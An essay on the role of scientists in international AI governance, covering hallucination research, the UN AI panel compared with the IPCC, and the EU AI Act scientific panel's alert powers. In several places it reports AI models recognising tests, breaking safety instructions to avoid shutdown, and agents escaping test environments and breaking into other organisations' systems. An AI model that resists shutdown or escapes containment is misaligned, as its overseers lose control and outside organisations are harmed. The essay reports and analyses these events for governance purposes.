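# Scientists in international AI governance: their role, who counts as one, and whether they can judge what AI systems produce

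## What it means to judge an AI output and to certify an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions, write computer code and prove theorems, but few of the people who rely on the results can check them. Governments have begun to appoint scientists to help. The United Nations General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 in February 2026, and a panel of 60 has supported enforcement of the European Union's AI Act since June. These scientists deal with both AI outputs and claims about AI systems. An *AI output* is a particular thing that a system produces, such as an answer, a proof, a diagnosis or a piece of code. A *claim about an AI system* concerns the system as a whole, for example that it is accurate, capable of some task, or safe to release. Judging an output takes different skills from judging a claim about a system. A mathematician who finds the flaw in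 a machine-written proof may not know how often the system makes such mistakes, and an engineer who measures the error rate of a diagnostic system may be unable to read a scan.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems at issue run on a language model, a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model to compute these probabilities in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust it until its probabilities match a very large collection of text as closely as they can manage. During post-training, they adjust it further towards answers that people find helpful and correct. Many systems also search the web or run calculations before answering, which reduces errors, but the model still generates the answer one word at a time.

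In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Why does a model get the grammar right and the date wrong? Grammar follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them. A birthday follows no pattern. Unless the training text contains it often enough, the model has nothing to go on except what birthdays generally look like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this into a theorem. They imagine a sorting test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are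 random false ones, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then:

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false texts among all the plausible ones. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it rates as likely and the share of the training data that those texts make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text offers no clue to the right date, sorting valid texts from false ones will be wrong half the time. The bound is then close to 1, so nearly every date the model gives will be false. The paper also shows, in a stylised setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh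 from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. These results assume error-free training text, which no developer has.

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that models make errors because they produce text one word at a time. Their bound applies to any model that fits the training text well, in whatever order it writes, and people also produce one word at a time.

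Post-training removes many of these errors, but not all. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong over three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, and it scored higher once the researchers wrote the scoring rule into the questions.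 They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025, in which each model generated two answers and both were withheld if they disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers on all four models.

Bottou and Schölkopf (2025), in *The Fiction Machine*, are less worried by the same behaviour. They argue that a language model keeps a story coherent by taking facts from its training data where it can and inventing plausible material to fill the gaps, and they regard this ability to invent as a key to intelligence. Whichever account is right, fluent text is easier to produce than true text, and a confident tone is poor evidence that a text is true. Readers still often treat it as good evidence, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member UN body (the UN Panel), warned in its preliminary report.

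### Four kinds of claim

Suppose someone claims that *a single output is true*, such as a statement that Kalai was born on 15 June. A birth certificate settles that. If the output is a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm every step, which is as close to certainty as any check described here. Many outputs can't be checked in either way. The UN Panel cites a machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that changed intravenous antibiotics to intravenous insecticides. Anyone fluent in both languages would catch this error at once, but a doctor or patient who needed the translation could not.

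To test the claim that *a system is usually right*, researchers compare its answers with known ones, using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring systems. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, the UN Panel puts the best models at about 95%, up from 36% in 2023. Chance has little effect on the score from a large benchmark, about one and a half percentage points either way with 4,326 questions. The larger worries are whether the questions resemble those people will really ask and whether the model was trained on the answers. Even if a score of 95% is sound, users can't tell from it which answers are in the wrong 5%.

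Certifying that a system is safe is harder than judging a single output, because the claim covers everything the system might do in use. One such claim is that an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, will stop whenever its operator orders it to. Evaluators can check this by testing, and a single failure would refute it, but no number of successes would prove it. Even if an agent obeys in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial. At a million orders a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. The UN Panel reports that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that some have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid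 shutdown. It also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a model that is harmless alone may be dangerous with access to a bank account.

Other claims are that *future systems will have some property*. Nobody can test a system that does not exist, so these claims rest on forecasts, which can be checked only by waiting or by looking at the forecaster's past record. The UN Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At the fast rate, systems would go from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take a five-day week in about nine months, and at the slow rate in about sixteen. Both figures depend on the trend continuing, which is in doubt. Governments still can't ignore such claims, because by the time the evidence arrives it may be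 too late to act on it.

### Judging, verifying and certifying

In ordinary speech, "judge", "verify" and "certify" overlap a good deal. If an AI system marks a shadow on a chest scan as cancer, a radiologist who studies the scan and agrees has *judged* the output, because she has drawn a conclusion from knowledge and experience where no mechanical test settles the matter. A laboratory that finds cancer cells in a tissue sample has *verified* it. Neither has *certified* the system, which would require a competent and independent body to test it against a stated requirement (say, that it finds 95 of every 100 cancers on scans of a given type), review the results, decide whether it meets the requirement, and issue a statement that hospitals may rely on.

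The formal terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two bodies that run the main system of international standardisation. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a claim is true, and it applies to claims about past events or existing results. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use, and it confirms only their "plausibility". A decision to release an AI system is a decision about future use, so a certificate that the system is safe to release would have to rest at least partly on validation, however many test results supported it. The standard also lets inspectors use "professional judgement" where requirements are general, as safety requirements are likely to be.

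A certificate also needs a stated requirement. "Safe" is too vague to be one until someone specifies the use, the harms to be avoided and how safe the system must be, and those choices are only partly scientific.

ISO/IEC reserves "certification" for statements by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. A company's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and an outside consultant the company controls counts as part of the company. Much of what the public hears about the safety of leading AI systems is declaration in this sense. The UN Panel found that AI developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

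A certificate is neither permanent nor a legal guarantee. The issuing body may repeat its checks, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirement. Developers update AI systems often, so a single examination at release would soon be out of date.

### Why non-specialists rely on experts

A minister given a certificate, or a patient given a diagnosis, can do almost none of this checking. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) remains a standard starting point on whether such a person can still rationally believe the result. Hardwig began with his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, though he didn't have the evidence, and that relativity is correct, though he lacked the mathematics to read the books that support it.

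Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who does not. B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because A has spent years systematically studying the subject. These reasons are about A and do not strengthen the case for p, and a sound chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig still concludes that B's belief is rational, even if B could not follow the evidence when A explained it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

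B could perhaps study a single question and think it through for himself, but if he tried to do this for every question on which he needs a view, he would end up with crude and untested opinions. He can ask other experts about A, which helps him choose whom to trust, but then he depends on those experts.

Hardwig does allow B to refuse to defer to A. A may have a stake in the answer, or may be lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test A's argument and so need not care much about the motive. Where the best experts disagree, B should suspend belief or, if he must decide, admit that he is choosing on some non-rational ground. B may also simply pick the wrong person, since without A's training he will spot only the more obvious frauds. This seems to be a problem for Hardwig's formula, which requires B to have good reasons for trusting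 A, because B is badly placed to get them. Hardwig answers that even a lesser expert knows more than B. This seems right for cardiology but less obviously right for AI safety testing, a field so young that nobody has a long record.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics experiment whose 99 authors measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the work alone, and many would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Similarly, each member of a panel that covers everything from computer chips to child psychology is a layperson for most of its report.

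Hardwig restricts his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and he expects experts to do better than laypeople where sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for finding the answer. Of the four kinds of claim, proofs and benchmark scores usually meet that condition. Inquiry may only narrow the range of answers about whether a system will stay safe in use or whether the systems of 2030 will have some ability, so the case for deferring to experts on those claims is weaker to that extent.

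### What people want the scientists to do

People who accept all of this still disagree about the scientists' proper role. Some want scientists to set out what the research shows, including where it is divided, and leave the decisions to governments. The UN Panel has a mandate of this kind, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Others want scientists to examine particular AI systems and help enforce the law, as the EU's panel does when it sends regulators a formal warning about a model. Others think that scientists who see a serious danger should campaign, in public and by name, for the measures they believe it requires. Still others hold that scientists have no special authority over what to do about AI, because knowing how the systems work doesn't entitle them to more say than any other citizen.

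## Scientists as assessors who inform governments without prescribing policy

A government deciding whether to restrict an AI system needs to know how likely the system is to cause harm, and must decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. Scientists can usually estimate the likelihood better than anyone else, but they have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable, and governments with different values will disagree about it. The main argument for confining scientists to assessment is that if a panel also advises on what risk is acceptable, any government that dislikes the advice has a reason to dismiss the evidence too.

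Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, told ambassadors in June 2026 that the Panel would quickly become politicised and struggle to keep to the evidence if it recommended policies (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026). Governments could instead bring their own values to that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the General Assembly created alongside the Panel. Hardwig's point about experts with a stake in the answer supports him, since scientists who have publicly backed a policy acquire a stake in the evidence for it.

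Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on facts than on policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Panel at its first meeting that it could help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, later told the ambassadors that members from 33 countries had agreed easily on most issues. China, Russia and the United States all have nationals on the Panel.

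Many governments have few experts of their own to ask. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It adds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

Assessment is hard to separate from advice, though. Choosing which findings are relevant to policy already steers governments towards some problems and away from others. The Panel also offers some mild opinions about policy. Its members write that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures, and they call a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Some governments want more of these opinions. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the Group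 of 77 developing countries and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, while India warned the Panel against prescribing policy at all.

### From resolution 79/325 to the preliminary report

Governments promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly set the Panel's terms in August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and the Assembly asked them to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The resolution gives them no power to demand data from developers, and military AI is outside their remit. According to the Panel's *FAQ*,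 it sets no rules and enforces none, and no part of the UN reviews or approves its findings.

The resolution contains almost nothing on how the Panel should reach its conclusions. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. The Panel's members had to devise their own procedure after they first met on 3 March 2026, four months before the Dialogue.

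The Panel's members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Volunteers kept the groups on schedule but had no extra say over the conclusions. A smaller editorial group, which grew out of a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, made urgent drafting decisions. Each member then read the whole text and could decline to sign it off, though nobody did. If anyone had declined, the Panel would have published the report anyway and stated the disagreement at the end.

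The report came out on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Its list of questions that the members could not answer confidently may be as useful. These include whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, how large the risk is that AI will help someone create a pandemic, and how well existing governance measures work.

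It is fair to call the report "preliminary." Ressa told the ambassadors that the members had roughly a month to debate it. Their published account of the process mentions no outside review and defers wider consultation with external experts.

The Panel has since worked even faster. In September it published its first thematic brief, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems over the summer. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the Panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. Bengio drew a similar line the same day between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits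 Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). But the announcement also describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", a sweeping judgement to attach to a brief that the Panel released unedited. Oweke had already pointed out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### How the IPCC works, and what it gives up

The usual model for this kind of work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It is far slower, taking six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. Governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate authors, and elect the scientific bureau that picks the writing teams. The authors send a first draft to outside experts. They then send a second draft to experts and governments, along with a draft of the short summary for policymakers.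 They have to respond to the comments on both drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then approve the summary sentence by sentence, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that the underlying chapters do not support. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without rewriting it.

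The summaries have authority largely because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. But the approval process also gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. At the Berlin session of 2014, delegates cut graphs from the summary on reducing emissions because the graphs grouped countries by income, which had obvious implications for who should pay. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The UN Panel's procedure prevents governments from deleting its graphs, but it also means that no government has endorsed them.

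IPCC authors must also use fixed scales to state how sure they are. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and combines the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). When the authors can estimate the probability of a result, they use a *likelihood* scale, on which "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" no more than 33%. In 2021, they judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely lead to 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming, and they had high confidence in that range. A reader can tell that the authors trust the evidence but still allow up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside the range.

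Labels like these would have improved the UN Panel's passage on jobs. The members cite a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They conclude that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the difference could also come from which workers the researchers studied and how they studied them. An IPCC author would have had to grade the conclusion, and would probably not have graded it highly on the basis of two studies.

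The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a third model. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in, so governments can influence the report but cannot veto its wording. The writers publish a report each year, with shorter updates in between, and also make no policy recommendations. Their scope is narrower than the UN Panel's, covering the capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI but not subjects such as agriculture.

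Ressa told the ambassadors that the UN Panel had relied on this report's synthesis of the risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed discussion in July whose participants saw views on AI risk converging across international meetings, partly because the two reports raise the same issues. Some of the agreement between the reports comes from shared sources and a shared chair, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

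### The evidence dilemma

The main reason not to copy the IPCC's timetable is that the evidence governments need may arrive too late to act on, a problem the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Bengio told the ambassadors that this happens because researchers need months or years to run, write up and publish a study, and companies deploy the technology in the meantime.

At the rates the Panel cites, the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete would grow between three and eight times between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate. That second figure is not a forecast, but a report that took six years to write would describe systems no longer in use.

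A government facing an uncertain danger has to weigh acting now against waiting for proof. Suppose the danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution costing 10 units would prevent all of it. Acting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units on average. Waiting saves the cost of the precaution if the danger is imaginary, but if the danger is real, waiting works out only if the proof arrives while the precaution can still help. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 0.2 × *q* × (100 − 10) = 18*q* units on average, so it beats acting now only if *q* is above about 56%.

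Scientists can help to estimate both the 20% and *q*. Governments should decide how to count the damage and who should pay for the precaution. Defenders of pure assessment have this division of labour in mind, but it depends on the scientists supplying the estimates. If they describe a danger without saying how probable it is, ministers will have to guess the probability.

Acting early is not always the right response to this dilemma. Anyone with a speculative fear can say that proof will come too late, and a precaution takes resources even if the danger never arrives. At the June briefing the South Korean delegate asked for governance that neither stifles innovation nor waits for harm to materialise, an aim that is hard to achieve even though it is easy to endorse. Bengio suggested borrowing from risk management by basing the decision on how much is at stake and accepting that some precautions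 will prove unnecessary.

Governments can also try to get the evidence sooner. The members of the Panel consider the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and they list several ways to shorten the wait: tests on real tasks, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. In the calculation, these measures raise *q*.

### How assessments gain influence

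Even a timely assessment may not influence what governments do. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, gives an influential account of when experts do sway governments. Officials facing a complicated problem are often unsure what their choices will lead to, and even where their country's interests lie, so they turn to people who seem to know. Haas calls these people an *epistemic community* if they are a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy project. Such a network can define the problem and narrow the options before negotiations begin. Its influence lasts if its members win posts in ministries and international organisations. Haas's examples include the scientists and officials who pressed for the controls on ozone-destroying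 chemicals that governments agreed in Montreal in 1987.

The people Haas describes wanted something done and worked to bring it about, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of scientists who prescribe nothing. The UN Panel is not an epistemic community in his sense. The General Assembly chose its members for their variety, and they may share standards of evidence without sharing a policy goal. If Haas is right about where scientists' influence comes from, the Panel will need another source.

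In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues studied cases where people tried to put environmental science to use. They found that scientific information is likely to affect decisions if the people involved see it as *credible* (technically sound), *salient* (relevant to the choice they face) and *legitimate* (produced fairly, with respect for differing values and interests). Strengthening one of these qualities tends to weaken another. Bringing governments into the drafting, for example, may make a report more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists. Oweke sees this tension in the negotiations over the UN Panel, where developing countries wanted governments to have some link to its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

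The first test came in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The programme, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, allotted the Panel's report an hour on the first morning for a presentation and brief reactions. The resolution provided only for a summary by the two diplomats who chaired the meeting, not for a negotiated text.

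The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence they found: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. All four agree with the Panel's report, but the list omits the report's central warning about safeguards.

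The Panel probably did little to produce this agreement. Delegates had raised the same four themes at the briefing in June, before anyone outside the Panel had read the report. Tanner and colleagues note that in the written consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. The simplest explanation is that governments took from the report what they already wanted, which in Cash's terms is a problem of salience.

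Some participants in the July discussion were more positive and thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, though others found the Dialogue abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the praise came from people with a stake in the process.

The report's influence may become clearer in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York. Its new co-chairs must then consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This gives the Panel's next report a more definite use than the first had. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States, which voted against the Panel's appointment, sent working-level officials to Geneva.

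### Did the Panel hide its disagreements?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticize the Panel for publishing a "smoothed broad consensus" when it exists to document scientific disagreement too. They expect 40 experts from different fields and regions to disagree, and they think much of the value of such a body comes from showing where they disagree. They also complain that the preliminary report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the harms of existing systems, without explaining how the members ranked their topics.

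The UN Panel's own description of its mandate includes a duty to document disagreement, which the resolution does not mention. The Panel writes that its report represents a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document". Tucker and colleagues misquote this as a statement that no member endorses every point, which would be a much more surprising admission. The Panel's wording allows for dissent but does not show whether there was any.

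Ressa told the ambassadors that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If the drafting removed the more alarming claims, some members are more worried than the text suggests. It presumably also removed some of the more hopeful claims about AI's benefits, since Ressa described long debates over the balance between risks and opportunities. Readers know that the members' opinions range more widely than the report does, but they can't tell how much more widely or on which points.

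The sign-off procedure does little to help. No member recorded a disagreement, but that is weak evidence that they all agreed. Bengio is right that no single member could block the report and that any of them could have had a disagreement recorded. But to record a doubt about one estimate, a member would have had to stand out as a dissenter from a report they mostly supported, after months of friendly work with the other members.

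Tucker and colleagues are less fair about disagreement in the research itself, which the members report in places. The members cite conflicting studies of employment and note that economic forecasts diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. But the members don't record where they drew different conclusions from the same studies.

As a remedy, Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its way of handling minority views, to present competing positions side by side, and to grade its confidence much as the IPCC does. These changes would have few drawbacks. Their request for summaries and records of the deliberations is harder to judge. Some members live under governments that pay close attention to what they say, and these members might speak less freely if they expected their remarks to appear in a record.

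In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani argues that the field has ways to generate evidence and has begun to build ways to synthesise it, but has no way to establish what researchers collectively believe. He proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, take on this role, starting with pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience. He rejects the objections that AI researchers disagree too much for a consensus process to be feasible and that policy is outside the conference's remit.

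A conference could consult thousands of researchers, whereas the UN Panel has 40 members. If the conference published the spread of their answers, governments could see the disagreements that a negotiated text conceals. It would be less qualified to assess questions about jobs, schools or human rights, because machine-learning researchers are not experts on those subjects. Many attendees work for the companies whose products they would be assessing. Developing countries fought for their seats on the UN Panel and would have little reason to regard a conference's assessment as theirs.

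## Scientists as examiners with legal powers

Yoshua Bengio, who told ambassadors that the UN Panel should recommend no policies, also sits on the EU Panel. His two posts do not conflict, because the EU Panel has a different job and can prompt an investigation of a particular company's model.

The argument for giving scientists this job is that AI companies hold many of the most important facts about their systems, and a review of published research will not find those facts. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument somewhat. OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet (Help Net Security,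 *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

In September a coalition of scientists, lawmakers and campaigners met alongside the UN General Assembly and called for independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. They pointed out that outside researchers, not the companies, had discovered breaches of Australia's public health system, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. Two of the speakers, Nicolas Moës and Adam Gleave, sit on the EU Panel.

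Inspection helps only if inspectors can get access and somebody acts on what they find. The EU has written rules for both, and they are detailed enough to show the strengths and weaknesses of such a scheme.

### How the EU Panel raises an alert

Part of the AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and underlie most chatbots and agents. The European Commission enforces this part through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU Panel can do none of these things itself, but it can give advice, send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, and ask the Office to obtain information from a company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025)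 sets out the procedures for these warnings and requests.

The Panel may issue a formal warning, called a *qualified alert*, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It may also issue one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Suspicion is a much lower standard than proof, which suits a warning system because the evidence dilemma is largely a problem of waiting for proof.

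Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time. They must describe the facts, give their reasons and name a contact at the company. If at least three of them want to hear from outsiders, the Chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions. Members who start an alert themselves will apparently work unpaid, because the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Most members have full-time academic jobs, so the lack of pay could matter more than the voting rule.

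The regulation requires a simple majority of all the Panel's members, 31 of 60, to issue the alert, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Panel might soften this through its rules of procedure, which can include a "silence procedure" where a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline.

The AI Office then has two weeks to deal with the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start once it has received everything. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can then request documents from the company, evaluate the model, or call for changes, including withdrawing the model from the market. A rapporteur (the expert who leads a task) and two contributors advise the Commission on these measures. The Commission may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the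 company further duties such as reporting serious incidents.

If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to tell the Panel why. This is a strange omission, because the Office must give reasons when it turns down the Panel's requests for information.

### How the Panel gets a company's information

Only a rapporteur can make such a request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers only what the task needs.

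The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. It may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, taking account of the company's trade secrets. It must report its decisions regularly to the Board. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request. Even after the company has answered, the Office may withhold the documents from the Panel if it foresees a risk to their security or confidentiality. Otherwise, only the rapporteur and two contributors on the Panel may read them, for a limited time, and the rapporteur must first explain how the three will keep the documents confidential.

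These limits protect trade secrets, but they fit badly with the majority rule. An alert based on a company's documents needs 31 votes, and at most three of the voters will have read the documents, so at least 28 must trust their colleagues. Hardwig's 99 physicists also trusted one another, but they could presumably have asked to see the data.

Members also depend on the Commission for a rapporteur. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint one for each task, after consulting the Chair. If members began an alert that the Commission did not welcome, they could be left without a rapporteur and so have no way to request documents. The Commission has little reason to obstruct scientists whose help it wants, but the regulation would not prevent it from doing so.

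The Panel's legal powers are therefore narrow. It can force the AI Office to consider a question within a fixed time, but it cannot force the Office to act or a company to answer a question.

### The Panel's first six months

Developers of general-purpose models had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fully investigate them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts in the meantime. It did not appoint the Panel until 1 June 2026, two months before it could fully investigate developers itself.

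Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, convened a special meeting of the Panel on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. So outside examiners can lose control of a model too, which is a reason to set standards for them.

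Since then the Panel has mostly supplied questions. The AI Office had already sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, on subjects including security and independent evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After the special meeting, Panel members contributed to a more pointed set of requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. On 23 November the Panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work, which ranges from cyber risk to harmful manipulation.

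The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert, and none has become public. That does not mean the procedure has failed, because an alert is meant to make the AI Office look at something, and the Office was already looking at these incidents. Nobody yet knows how the Office would treat a warning it did not want.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

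The companies may have a good defence, because the models escaped during tests and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A Commission official told reporters that the Act exempts a model in testing but applies once the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the Commission would have no power over a dangerous model until its developer released it, and an alert before then would achieve little.

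### Examiners outside the EU Panel

Several governments employ their own examiners. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both have tested leading models before release, but neither began with a legal power to demand access, so they have worked through agreements with developers.

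In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but the network itself does not inspect anyone. The word "safety" has been removed from all three names, which suggests that governments find it easier to cooperate on measurement than on deciding what is safe.

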